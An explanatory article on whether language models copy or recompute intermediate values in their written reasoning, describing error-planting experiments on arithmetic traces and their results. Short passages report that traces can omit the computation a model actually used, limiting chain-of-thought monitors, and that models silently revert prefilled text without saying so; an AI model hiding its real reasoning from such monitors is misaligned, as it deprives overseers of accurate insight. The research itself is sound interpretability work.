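# Do language models copy the results they have already written, or compute them again?

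## What are copying and recomputation when a model writes out its steps?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. Given a problem in arithmetic or logic, a current model usually writes out a series of steps before its final answer. Researchers call these steps the model's chain of thought, or its trace. Many steps produce an intermediate value, which is a result that a later step needs, such as a subtotal in a long addition.

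When a language model needs an intermediate result it has already written, it can copy the result from the text or recompute it. Recomputing means deriving the value again internally, from the question or from earlier steps, without writing the derivation down. If the written steps contain no mistakes, both methods give the same number, so the text alone does not show which one the model used.

A sum of two three-digit numbers is enough to show the difference. GPT-OSS-20B is a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Told to add 204 and 443 in steps, it splits 443 into 400, 40 and 3 and writes:

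204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644, 644 + 3 = 647

The example comes from *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study of three-digit addition. The last step needs the value 644, which the network can get from more than one place.

### How a model reads its own text

A model first splits its text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or short runs of digits. The GPT-OSS models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*.

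The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which its layers then revise one after another. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers and 20.9 billion parameters, according to the review *LLMs4All* (2025); the older GPT-3 has 96 layers. An internal state is the vector at one token after one layer. Each layer adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running sum as a communication channel, in which whatever one layer has added stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

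Most of the work inside a layer concerns one token at a time. The exception is attention, which connects tokens with each other. Each layer has several attention heads, small units that run in parallel, and in the words of Elhage and colleagues, "The fundamental action of attention heads is moving information." Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the operation as a weighted sum. For the token at position i, a head computes

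output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W, summed over all positions j ≤ i

Here x(j) is the internal state at position j, W is a learned matrix, and the weights a(i, j) are positive and add up to one. The weights depend on the states at both positions, so the same head can retrieve a subtotal in one sentence and something else in the next. The condition j ≤ i means that a token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens.

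After the last layer, the network converts the final state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs. Lincroft and colleagues stress that each run can use only the trained weights and the text so far.

The trace and the question are both text to the left of the next token, so the network can attend to either. When it produces 647, its attention can draw on the states over "644", over "604" and "40", and over "204" and "443" in the user's message. The question stays in the context as the trace grows, so a written result is never the only possible source of a number.

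The internal states of later tokens also contain information about the question. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) made ten copies of each word problem that differed only in the last digit of one number. A classifier that could compare the ten copies was then used to predict that digit from the internal state at the last token of the prompt. It was right 79 to 88 percent of the time on average in three models and 92 to 97 percent of the time in a fourth, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In the fourth model, even a colour word in an irrelevant added sentence could be identified nearly every time. The network therefore has information it could use to recompute a result, though this doesn't show that it uses it.

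Within a run, information only moves upwards through the layers. A result computed at layer 20 can influence layers 21 to 24, at the same token and at later ones, but no lower layer. Writing the result down as a token gets around this restriction, because the token enters the next run at the bottom layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this is the only way for information to travel from later layers back to earlier ones. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace at some point, and the trace serves as the model's working memory. Deriving a result without writing out the steps has to fit into the remaining layers, whereas copying a written result takes little more than attending to the right token. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes "iteration heads",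 attention heads that attend to the model's own earlier output and carry interim results forward, for example from "Step 4" to "Step 5".

### Three sources for the number 644

At the step 644 + 3 = 647 the network can obtain 644 in these ways:

- **From the written result.** Attention fetches 644 from the trace, a few tokens back, and the network adds 3. This is copying.
- **From the earlier step.** Attention fetches 604 and 40, the network adds them internally, and then it adds 3. This is recomputation from the trace.
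- **From the question.** The network works from 204 and 443. It may form 644 on the way, as 204 + 440, or it may add the two numbers outright and reach 647 without forming 644 at all. On this route the written steps contribute nothing to the number.

Once the model has written a token, later runs take it as input, but their computation may ignore it. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), an abstract account of how language models process text, describes the same possibility.

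A model can copy and recompute at the same time. Attention heads work in parallel and add their results to the same running sum, so one head can copy the written 644 while others help compute it again. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, found such parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B when it reasoned about invented categories. Some pathways drew the answer from the question and others from the trace. In the addition task, Kang and colleagues changed a number in the trace and looked at the probabilities for the next result. Often the original number and the number that followed from the changed text both received a noticeable share. They conclude that a step usually mixes the two processes, with weights that vary from case to case. If copying accounted for 70 percent of the probability on every run and recomputation for 30 percent, an experimenter who recorded only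 the most likely number would see copying every time and miss the recomputation.

How well a model can calculate without writing out its steps depends on the operation. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models without long traces excel at addition but do very poorly at multiplication and division. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems, Qwen-7B gets 23.1 percent right when it must answer at once and 91.1 percent when it may write a trace. So for most of these problems, the model cannot reliably reach the answer without a trace. But a single step in such a problem can be as easy as 604 + 40, and recomputing that step is much easier than solving the whole problem.

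The jump from 23.1 to 91.1 percent does not prove copying, because every additional token also gives the network another pass through all its layers. Pan and colleagues discuss experiments in which models solved complex tasks after producing only rows of dots in place of reasoning. A trace can help partly through this extra computation, so we can't tell from a gain in accuracy how much of the help came from the numbers in the text.

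### Recomputation and written checks

Models also check their results in writing. In one trace for 693 + 214, GPT-OSS-20B reached 907 and then wrote, "Wait, check: 693 + 200 = 893." *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the sentences of reasoning traces by function, and one of its categories is "Verifying Intermediate Results". The sentences in it are typically short remarks that confirm or question a calculation the model has just finished.

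A written check adds tokens that later steps can copy. Recomputation in the sense used above leaves no written record, so a trace without any check may come from a network that derived every number twice. A written check also doesn't guarantee that the network derived the result again. In the trace for 693 + 214, the number 893 already appeared a few tokens before the check, and the network could have copied it from there.

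### Ways of looking behind the text

Researchers need more evidence than an error-free trace provides. They get much of it by putting a wrong number into the trace and checking whether the output follows it. Three other methods study the network's internals.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a particular value, say 644, from the model's internal states. If it succeeds, the states contain enough information to work out the value, but the probe may be adding the inputs 604 and 40 itself. A failure is also weak evidence that the value is absent. Shalev Merin found that an ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, read the copied digit correctly only 12 to 27 percent of the time.

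*Activation patching* tests what the network uses. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and puts an internal state from one run into the other. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a state from "The Eiffel Tower is in", which changes the completion of "The Colosseum is in" from Rome to Paris. For the sum, the researcher could take the state at the subtotal 444 in a run on 204 + 243 and use it to replace the state at 644. If the output changed from 647 to 447, the last step must have been using the state at that position.

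*Attribution* estimates how much each earlier token contributed to the output, for instance by deleting the token and measuring how far the probability of 647 falls. A large contribution from "644" would suggest copying, while large contributions from "204" and "443" would suggest that the model computed the result from the question. Raw attention weights are a poor measure of attribution because, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply.

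### Why the source of a number matters

Suppose the model had mistakenly written 604 + 40 = 634. If the last step copies 634 and adds 3, it gives 637, and anything that uses that result is wrong too. If the last step adds 604 and 40 again before adding 3, it gives the correct result, 647. If the model had instead made the mistake one step earlier, writing 204 + 400 = 614, recomputing from the earlier steps would repeat the error, and only computing from the question itself would avoid it.

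Mistakes do spread in this way. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small Qwen model to write out long multiplications and then changed single values in its traces. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in the working for 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of the correct 59451. They compare written values to variables in a computer program, which later instructions read and use as they are. They also found some easy substeps where the model took a shortcut and did not use the written value. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026), which proposes a training method for mathematical reasoning, treats the numbers a model computed, rather than took from the question, as the source of overconfident errors that then cascade.

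Recomputation protects the answer, but it makes the trace a less reliable record of how the model reached it. If the model computed 647 directly from 204 and 443, the lines about 604 and 644 are correct arithmetic but did not produce the result. Kang and colleagues distinguish between causing an answer and justifying it. Someone who has to show the working for 4 + 7 may recall 11 from memory and only then write down some steps. The steps are good reasons to believe the answer, but they don't record how the person got it. In a network, the written steps can differ even more from the actual process because several pathways contribute at once, and Pan and colleagues note that a single written line of reasoning can capture at most one of them.

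Whether models copy or recompute matters beyond arithmetic because developers want to use traces for oversight. Korbak and colleagues recommend research into automated monitors that read a model's trace and flag signs of intended misbehaviour, but they warn that traces are incomplete. They distinguish tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning from tasks where it only tends to write it out. When a task is hard enough, some of the information the model uses has to be in the text. A model can probably add 204 and 443 without writing any steps, so even a tidy trace of that sum might not contain any of the information the model used.

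## How can a planted wrong number tell the two apart?

If a researcher changes a value the model has already written but not the question, copying and recomputing will give different numbers. A model that copies will use the wrong number in its later steps, while one that recomputes from the question will continue as it would have without the change.

### The steps of the test

To test the last step of the trace for 204 + 443, which ends 604 + 40 = 644, 644 + 3 = 647, the researcher does the following:

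1. Let the model solve the problem, and keep the trace only if the answer is right.
2. Replace one intermediate value with a wrong one, for example 644 with 744 in both places where it appears.
3. Delete the text after the point of interest, here everything after the last equals sign.
4. Prefill the edited text, which means supplying it as the beginning of the model's own reply, so that the model has to continue from "604 + 40 = 744, 744 + 3 =".
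5. Compare the output with 647 and with 747.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) ran a version of this test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It used only correct answers with at least three written steps, and planted the error a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Since the model had solved each problem before the edit, a wrong answer afterwards probably comes from the edit. It can also come from chance, because many models generate tokens partly at random. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) therefore sampled eight continuations from every edited trace. Its mathematics set contained only the 600 competition problems that all nine of its models had solved.

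Where the edited text goes also matters. If the researcher shows the model an edited trace and asks for the answer in a new message, the model gets another chance to work from the question. To avoid this, Jia and Mu make it continue from the middle of the trace. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the test, asked for the final answer in a new message. Quoting the trace inside the user's message causes a different problem, because models often miss errors in their own output that they catch in text from elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports an average gap of 64.5 percent.

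### Three places to read the output

The narrowest measurement looks only at the next number. The researcher cuts the text right after an equals sign and records what the model writes there, as Kang and colleagues did with 256 addition traces they had put into a fixed format. This isolates a single step and lets the researcher compare the probabilities of several candidate numbers. But it doesn't show whether the error would have reached the final answer. It also gives the model almost no chance to point out the error, because the text after an equals sign should be a number.

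A second option is to leave the trace complete and read only the final answer. Liu (2026) did this in *The Readout Shortcut* with three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, on GSM8K school word problems. Each prefilled text ended with "####", the marker after which the model gives its answer. This method shows which number in a finished trace the answer depends on, but it can't show how the model used earlier values while writing the trace, and Liu makes no claim about that. A finished trace normally states the result in its last line, so an error planted further up may have no effect simply because the model copies that line.

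In free continuation, the model writes the rest of the trace and the answer itself. This is the closest of the three to ordinary use, and it shows whether the model comments on the error. But it doesn't reliably show what happened at any single step. The model might copy 744 into the next sum, point out the error a line later, redo the sum in writing and finish with 647. A researcher who looked only at the final answer would wrongly conclude that the planted value had no influence.

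With all three readouts, the result applies to the edited text. In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, Boman (2026) says such an experiment measures "stage sensitivity", meaning that the output changes under a specified intervention. This doesn't show that the edited part is the only cause of the output.

### Counting the outcomes

The edit to 744 has three possible outcomes. The *counterfactual* answer, 747, is the result of doing the remaining arithmetic correctly with the planted value. The *original* answer, 647, is the one the model gave before the edit. Anything else, such as 657, counts as *other*. Kang and colleagues make the counterfactual answer easy to calculate by taking the planted value from a related problem. For 204 + 443 they use 204 + 243, which differs in one digit, so only one input changes at each step.

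The propagation rate is the share of edited traces in which the error reaches the output:

propagation rate = counterfactual outputs ÷ (counterfactual + original + other outputs)

The counts in this table are invented, for 200 edited traces under two readouts:

| Readout (invented data) | Counterfactual | Original | Other | Propagation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number | 120 | 70 | 10 | 120 ÷ 200 = 60% |
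| Free continuation | 30 | 164 | 6 | 30 ÷ 200 = 15% |

Both rows could describe the same model if it often carries the planted value into the next sum and corrects the error later. A propagation rate therefore means little unless we know which output the researcher measured.

The measured copying rate also depends on how the researcher treats the "other" outputs. Zhu and colleagues count an edit as successful only if the output matches a simulated calculation with the planted value. That rule gives 60 percent for the first row. Counting every changed output would give 130 ÷ 200, or 65 percent. Jia and Mu label wrong final answers in general as propagation, which would raise the second row from 15 percent to 18. They concede that in borderline cases a wrong answer may not come from the planted step.

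Some edits cannot change the answer. If a later step takes the larger of two totals, lowering the smaller one has no effect, so a model that copies the edited total gives the same answer as one that recomputes it. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, checked by hand that each planted error would alter the result if the model followed it. Liu dropped problems in which the replacement numbers happened to leave the right answer in the text.

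Another necessary check is to prefill the unedited trace and see whether the model gives its original answer again. In Liu's experiment, a Qwen model did so in 100 percent of cases and a Llama model in 99.6 percent, but Gemma-2-2B did so in only 60.4 percent. Liu attributes Gemma's lower rate to the way the prefilled text interacts with its chat format. Without this baseline, a reader would blame the planted errors for failures caused by the prefilling itself.

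### Why one edit is often not enough

A single edit distinguishes copying from everything else, but it doesn't show where an original answer came from. In "604 + 40 = 744, 744 + 3 =", the previous line still contains 604 and 40, so recomputing from that line and recomputing from the question both give 647. The 70 original outputs in the first row of the invented table could have come from either computation.

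A second edit separates the two routes. The researcher also changes 604 to 504, so the trace reads:

204 + 400 = 504, 504 + 40 = 744, 744 + 3 =

Copying the last subtotal still gives 744 + 3 = 747. Recomputing it from the previous written line now gives 504 + 40 + 3 = 547. Recomputing from the question gives 647.

| Edited text | Copying | Recomputing from the previous line | Recomputing from the question |
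|---|---|---|---|
| 604 + 40 = 744, 744 + 3 = | 747 | 647 | 647 |
| 204 + 400 = 504, 504 + 40 = 744, 744 + 3 = | 747 | 547 | 647 |

The three predictions differ in their first digit, so the test also works on a model that writes numbers one digit at a time. Recording the probabilities of all three numbers helps because a single step can combine several sources.

Even in this version, an answer of 647 is ambiguous. The network could compute it from the question or by adding 204 + 400 from the first line again, followed by 40 and 3. Changing 400 to 300 distinguishes the two. In "204 + 300 = 504, 504 + 40 = 744, 744 + 3 =", recomputing from the written steps gives 547, whether the network starts from 204 + 300 or from 504. Real traces often need more changes. GPT-OSS-20B first repeats the user's question and then writes out 204 + 400 + 40 + 3, so the correct numbers appear in several more places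 before the first sum.

### Other explanations for the same output

**Unedited copies.** A subtotal usually appears at least twice, once as the result of a sum and once at the start of the next. If a researcher changes only the second 644 in "604 + 40 = 644, 644 + 3 =" to 744, the model may still output 647 by copying the first 644, which looks like recomputation. Researchers can check for this by comparing edits to one copy with edits to every copy, which made a very large difference in Kang and colleagues' addition traces. Yee and colleagues built this comparison into their design by changing a number that the text had already stated correctly, the first appearance of a newly calculated number, or two appearances of such a number together. An automatic search for digits doesn't find every copy, because it misses "half" and doesn't match "0.7" with "70%". Yee and colleagues removed such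 cases from their sets of calculation errors.

**Values that are easy to derive.** A model that can add 204 and 443 at once can get the answer without using a planted subtotal, so a low propagation rate on this sum may not carry over to harder problems. Researchers can measure how easily a model does this by asking for the answer without a trace. When Liu tried this with problems that models had solved in writing, the models got between 1.4 and 10.6 percent right. Zhu and colleagues found that their model, trained to answer directly, struggled from three-digit by three-digit multiplication onwards and failed completely on larger numbers. If a model fails this check but still gives its original answer after an edit, it is unlikely to have worked that answer out from the question alone. It may still have derived it from the previous line, since one step of a hard problem is often easy, so a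 full control would test that step separately.

**Implausible edits.** A model may accept 645 in place of 644 but reject 6,440, so researchers usually plant a number close to the correct one. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), which plants errors to test automated graders, shifts a number by one or two, swaps two digits or changes a single digit. Two other studies tested whether the size of the error matters. Yee and colleagues compared adding 1 with adding 101, and all three of their models recovered more often from the larger error. Jia and Mu replaced n with n + 1, 2n and 2n + 3 and found differences of at most 4 percentage points. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since for a value of 20, Jia and Mu's largest edit gives 43, while adding 101 gives 121.

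A network that checks 604 + 40 can detect a small error such as 645 as well as a large one such as 744. One way to avoid this is to change the inputs too, as in "204 + 300 = 504, 504 + 40 = 544, 544 + 3 =", so that every line is correct and the trace contradicts only the question. But copying and recomputing from the previous line would both give 547, so this version can only show whether the model follows the trace or the question.

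An edited trace may differ from what the model would have written in ways that have nothing to do with the wrong number. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding text, and *off-policy* otherwise. To get on-policy edits, they let the model write the next sentence many times and keep a version with the desired content. They developed this method for decisions such as whether to blackmail someone. In arithmetic, it would mean waiting for the model to make the mistake by itself, which could take very many attempts on a sum like 204 + 443. Yee and colleagues examined a sample of mistakes that models had made unprompted in word problems, and saw behaviour similar to that after planted mistakes.

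As another control, von Recum and colleagues also tested harmless edits, in which a different model paraphrased the trace or added a correct step. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy, so some of the effect of a planted error may come from the change in wording around it. Boman proposes comparing a direct answer with answers that follow the model's own trace, a correct trace from outside, a minimally corrupted trace and an irrelevant trace of the same length.

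These controls may matter most for large models. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models predict the next token more confidently after their own text than after another model's. This difference was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave frontier models prefilled opinions that contradicted their usual preferences. The models often went back to those preferences without reporting that the prefilled text wasn't theirs. In an arithmetic trace, a model that went back to its own answer without reporting the planted number would look the same as one that was simply recomputing.

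When the model continues freely after the planted error, it can reach the correct answer, 647, either without mentioning the error (a silent bypass) or after writing a correction such as "wait, 604 + 40 is 644". The difference matters because a written correction puts the right value back into the text, where the last step can copy it. Kang and colleagues object to scoring by final answer alone for a related reason. A model that corrects the error and a model that follows it may both be using the trace, but only the one that corrects it ends with the right number.

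The control is to read the continuations. Yee and colleagues did this by hand, after failing to build an accurate enough automatic labeller. Jia and Mu used a language model as the judge and tested how much its instructions affected the labels. Of the 15,336 continuations that had not propagated the error, the judge labelled between 4.0 and 89.2 percent as silent bypass, depending on which of four wordings of the instructions it received. Two human annotators labelled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4 percent of the labels. They agreed on all 500 about whether the error had propagated.

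## Do later steps change when a written value is changed?

Later steps do change in most experiments, though the share of edits that take effect varies widely. It depends on the task, how the model learned to write its steps, and whether the text still contains the correct value in another form.

### The first tests

In April 2023, Gao found in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* that GPT-4 did not carry forward 68 percent of the errors in its solutions to school word problems. Lanham and colleagues ran a larger test that July. Their 175-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions from eight test sets, most of them about science, logic or general knowledge rather than arithmetic. It wrote 100 traces for each question, averaging four sentences each.

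A separate model made the mistakes. Its prompt contained three example sentences, each shown before and after someone had added an error, and then a sentence from a real trace to rewrite. In one example, a runner completes 32 laps an hour and a walker 12, a difference of 20. The version with the error gives 30 laps, 10 laps and a difference of 15. Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80 percent of the model's rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake. They replaced the original sentence with the new one, deleted everything after it, and let the tested model finish the trace before they asked for its answer.

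In one algebra question, 30 percent of a population own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2 percent, which was option D. After the edit changed 24 percent to 20 percent, the model wrote a result of 6 percent. That was not an option, and the model chose C, 4.67 percent. The calculation clearly used the planted number. But 7.2 is slightly closer to 6 than 4.67 is, so a model that always picked the nearest option would still have chosen D, and the test would have counted the planted mistake as having no effect.

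For each position of the mistake, Lanham and colleagues recorded how often the final answer stayed the same. They combined these rates into a score between 0 and 1, roughly the average share of answers that changed.

| Test set | Subject | Score with planted mistakes | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | Logical reasoning | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
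| HellaSwag | Completing a text | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | School science | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The answers changed about half the time on algebra and rarely on easy science questions, nearly all of which the model could answer without writing out its steps. The score counts any changed answer, whether or not it follows from the planted value, and misses mistakes that the model corrected in later steps.

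To study model size, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model's answer after a trace differed from its answer without one, rather than planting mistakes. This measure takes less computation and ranked the tasks in much the same order as the planted mistakes had. On seven of the eight test sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, changes became rarer as the models grew and as the sums became easier. The larger models therefore depended less on having a trace, but this doesn't show how they would respond to a wrong number in one.

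*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gives more direct evidence by examining arithmetic errors in the traces of models of different sizes. Accuracy fell by 18 percent on average, with large drops in the smaller models. In a problem about buttons, GPT-4o mini used the wrong value in its later steps without flagging it and reached a wrong answer. Size may still matter less than training. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Young's comparison of 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, in which training method was a better predictor of the traces' faithfulness than parameter count.

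Counting changed answers is a loose test for arithmetic, because the written steps determine exactly which numbers should change. In *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, Tan (2023) checked for these changes by turning each written solution into a graph, where every number is a variable with arrows to the numbers that depend on it. Suppose a solution calculates 3 × 12 = 36 pencils and 4 × 10 = 40 pens, and then 36 + 40 = 76 items. The total depends on both subtotals, but neither subtotal depends on the other. If a researcher changes 36 to 46, a model that follows its written solution should still write 40 pens but give 86 as the total. Tan found that models that wrote correct solutions followed their graphs to a fairly large extent, though in some models other processes also seemed to contribute to the answer.

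### Editing a long multiplication

Zhu and colleagues controlled the training as well as the edits. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B separately on two tasks, with up to 100,000 problems for each problem size, and held back a tenth of the problems for testing. Every training trace for a task followed the same procedure.

The first task was long multiplication. The trace shows the first number multiplied by each digit of the second, with a digit and a carry written at every step, and then the addition of the partial products.

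The second was an exercise in dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. The model receives a grid of numbers and must find the largest total along any path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. Its trace is a second grid, which gives the largest total for reaching each cell:

total(i, j) = max(total(i − 1, j), total(i, j − 1)) + cell(i, j)

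The model adds the number in the cell to the larger of two totals, the one above and the one to the left. If those totals are 20 and 56 and the cell contains 61, it writes 56 + 61, or 117.

Before editing any values, Zhu and colleagues tested which parts of the trace the model needed. They removed the words from the multiplication traces, so that "3*1=3, digit 3, carry 0" became "3*1 3 0", and trained a model on the shortened version. It did about as well as one trained on the full text, and sometimes better. They also trained models to store each result in a single special token instead of as digits. Accuracy barely changed on multiplication but fell by 9 percent on 4-by-5 grids. The intermediate values evidently matter more than the wording around them. But these models were trained on the shorter formats, so the results don't show that a model trained on full traces would stay accurate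 if someone deleted the words from them.

Zhu and colleagues next tested whether the written values affect later steps. In each trace for a product of two four-digit numbers or a 4-by-4 grid, they replaced one number with a random number of the same length, keeping the first digit if the number had two or more digits. The model then continued from the edited value.

The edit to 8493 × 7 shows the effect digit by digit. This is the first partial product in a problem such as 8493 × 8877, and the model works from right to left:

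| Step | Original trace | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 = 21 | digit 1, carry 2 | digit 1, carry 4 (planted) |
| 9 × 7 = 63, plus the carry | digit 5, carry 6 | digit 7, carry 6 |
| 4 × 7 = 28, plus the carry | digit 4, carry 3 | digit 4, carry 3 |
| 8 × 7 = 56, plus the carry | digit 9, carry 5 | digit 9, carry 5 |
| Partial product | 59451 | 59471 |

The planted carry of 4 turns 63 + 2 = 65 into 63 + 4 = 67. One digit changes from 5 to 7, but the next carry is 6 either way, so the later digits stay the same and the partial product rises by 20. If the model then added everything correctly, its answer to 8493 × 8877 would also rise by 20, from 75,392,361 to 75,392,381. The model used the written 4 even though the edited line still contained the product 21, from which the correct carry of 2 was easy to recover.

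On multiplication, 7,383 of 9,999 edits (73.8 percent) led to the output that a correct calculation with the planted value would give. These edits ranged from changing a carry, which feeds into several more calculations, to changing the number in the line that states the final result, which the model then only had to repeat.

The success rate was considerably higher on the grids, but part of the difference may come from the scoring. In one of the 5-by-5 grids that Zhu and colleagues print, the total 117 from above lies off the best path. Replacing it with 127 should change the total to its right from 124 to 134, but the correct final answer is still 498, which the model can reach whether or not it uses the 127.

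### Where the edits failed

Zhu and colleagues sorted the 2,616 failed multiplication edits by type:

| Type of failure | Edits | Share of all edits |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: the model skips the written digits in an easy step | 1,291 | 12.9% |
| Addition: the model adds the partial products incorrectly | 767 | 7.7% |
| Reconstruction: a partial product conflicts with the digits above it | 496 | 5.0% |
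| Miscellaneous | 56 | 0.6% |
| Copying: a partial product appears incorrectly in the addition | 6 | 0.1% |

Almost half of the failures were shortcuts, usually in multiplications by 0 or 1. In the working for 7967 × 1000, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still gave 7967000 as the partial product. It seems to have learned that multiplying by 1 means repeating the number, so it could copy 7967 from the problem instead of using the digits it had just written. This is the simplest form of recomputation from the question.

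The addition and reconstruction errors are ambiguous because a model can fail the test either by ignoring the planted value or by reading it and then adding incorrectly. The 73.8 percent figure may therefore understate how often the model used the planted value. Excluding the shortcuts, the success rate is 84.8 percent (7,383 of 8,708). Only six edits failed because the model copied a partial product incorrectly into the addition. It almost always copied written numbers to a new line correctly, and most of its other failures came in steps that required a calculation.

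A model can skip a written value only if it can do the missing calculation within a single run. Zhu and colleagues explored this limit with 5-by-5 grids whose totals the model stored in special tokens. They merged neighbouring tokens to leave a 3-by-3 grid, so getting from one stored entry to the next took up to three rounds of comparing and adding instead of one. They then used probes to try to read the next entry from the model's internal states just before the model produced it. Merging made little difference to the probes' accuracy for values of one or two digits, but for larger values accuracy fell almost to zero.

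The model has more difficulty doing without a written value when the calculation behind it is longer. The limit will differ between models, and this one was small and trained on a single task. Even here, the size of the numbers mattered as well as the number of operations, so the number of skipped steps isn't enough to predict whether a model can recompute a value.

### Do written values act like program variables?

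Zhu and colleagues conclude that later steps do change when a written value is changed, apart from the shortcuts. Changing the carry in 8493 × 7 changed the later results that depended on it, just as overwriting a variable in a program would.

A program that overwrites a variable normally loses the old value, but the network can often work it out again from the question and the earlier lines. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) proposes a looser comparison, in which the whole text is the state of a process, meaning everything that one run of the network passes on to the next. The paper compares the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word to a whiteboard each time. This person depends entirely on the whiteboard, but can do several calculations mentally before writing down a result.

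The same process can copy some values and recompute others. Levy and colleagues give the example of the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on), each of which is computed from all the earlier ones. A procedure could write down only every second number and recompute the missing ones each time it runs. Editing a written number would change its output, because it needs the written numbers to compute the rest. A successful edit therefore shows that the model used the edited value, but not how much else it recomputed.

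Training may also explain much of the copying that Zhu and colleagues found. In their training traces, the carry was always correct and always in the same place. A model could read it without ever making an error, so training did not push the model to compare the carry with the product beside it.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tested what happens when the training traces do contain errors. The task was to keep track of a state that changes with each input and to write down the new state every time. To predict the next state, the trained models relied mainly on the current input and the last state in the trace, and ignored the states before it. When the trace contained a false state, one model predicted the next token correctly only 1.7 percent of the time. After training on traces with such errors, it was right 89.6 percent of the time. The proposed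 explanation is that the retrained model recovers the correct state from its internal states at the previous step.

The same network can thus follow almost every false value or recover from most of them, depending on its training examples. General models learn from text in many formats, including text with mistakes and corrections, so they may well copy less consistently than a model that has seen only correct multiplications.

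*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied carries in additions that a general model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, wrote out in its own words. Dalton prevented the model from attending to chosen phrases in the trace while it wrote the rest, rather than planting wrong values, and measured how often the digit in the relevant column changed in problems that the model had otherwise solved correctly.

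Hiding the phrase that contains the carry did about as much damage as hiding a random phrase, which suggests that the carry isn't stored in one place, as a program variable would be. A carry often appears twice in a trace, first when the model works it out (the tens add up to 12, so write 2 and carry 1) and again when it adds the carry to the next column (2 + 4 + 1). Dalton therefore hid both phrases together. In the final version of the model, this changed the digit significantly more often than hiding a random pair of phrases. In a version from earlier in training, the difference was within the margin of error.

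Dalton also kept the original trace fixed and measured how much hiding each phrase changed the model's predictions for the later text. Phrases that applied a carry had more influence in the final version than in the early one. Formatting and repetitions of the problem had little influence in either. The difference between versions was smaller in subtraction, which uses borrowing instead of carrying.

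These results are consistent with the model being able to get a carry from more than one place in its text. They do not show which number it would use if those places gave different values, because hiding a phrase removes information without adding a false value. Hiding the pairs of phrases also disrupted digits in other columns and affected whether the model finished its answer, so the missing carry may not explain the whole effect.

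## What does a model do when it keeps writing after a planted error?

A model that continues freely after a planted error can take four courses. Suppose a researcher has planted 744 in place of 644 in the trace for 204 + 443:

| Course | What the model writes after "604 + 40 = 744" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the error forward | 744 + 3 = 747 | 747 |
| Spoken correction | Wait, 604 + 40 = 644. Then 644 + 3 = 647 | 647 |
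| Silent bypass | 644 + 3 = 647 | 647 |
| Steering back | 744 − 97 = 647 | 647 |

The model relies on the planted value, 744, only in the first case. In a spoken correction, it rejects 744 but may then rely on the new value, 644. In a silent bypass, it doesn't use 744 in the sum.

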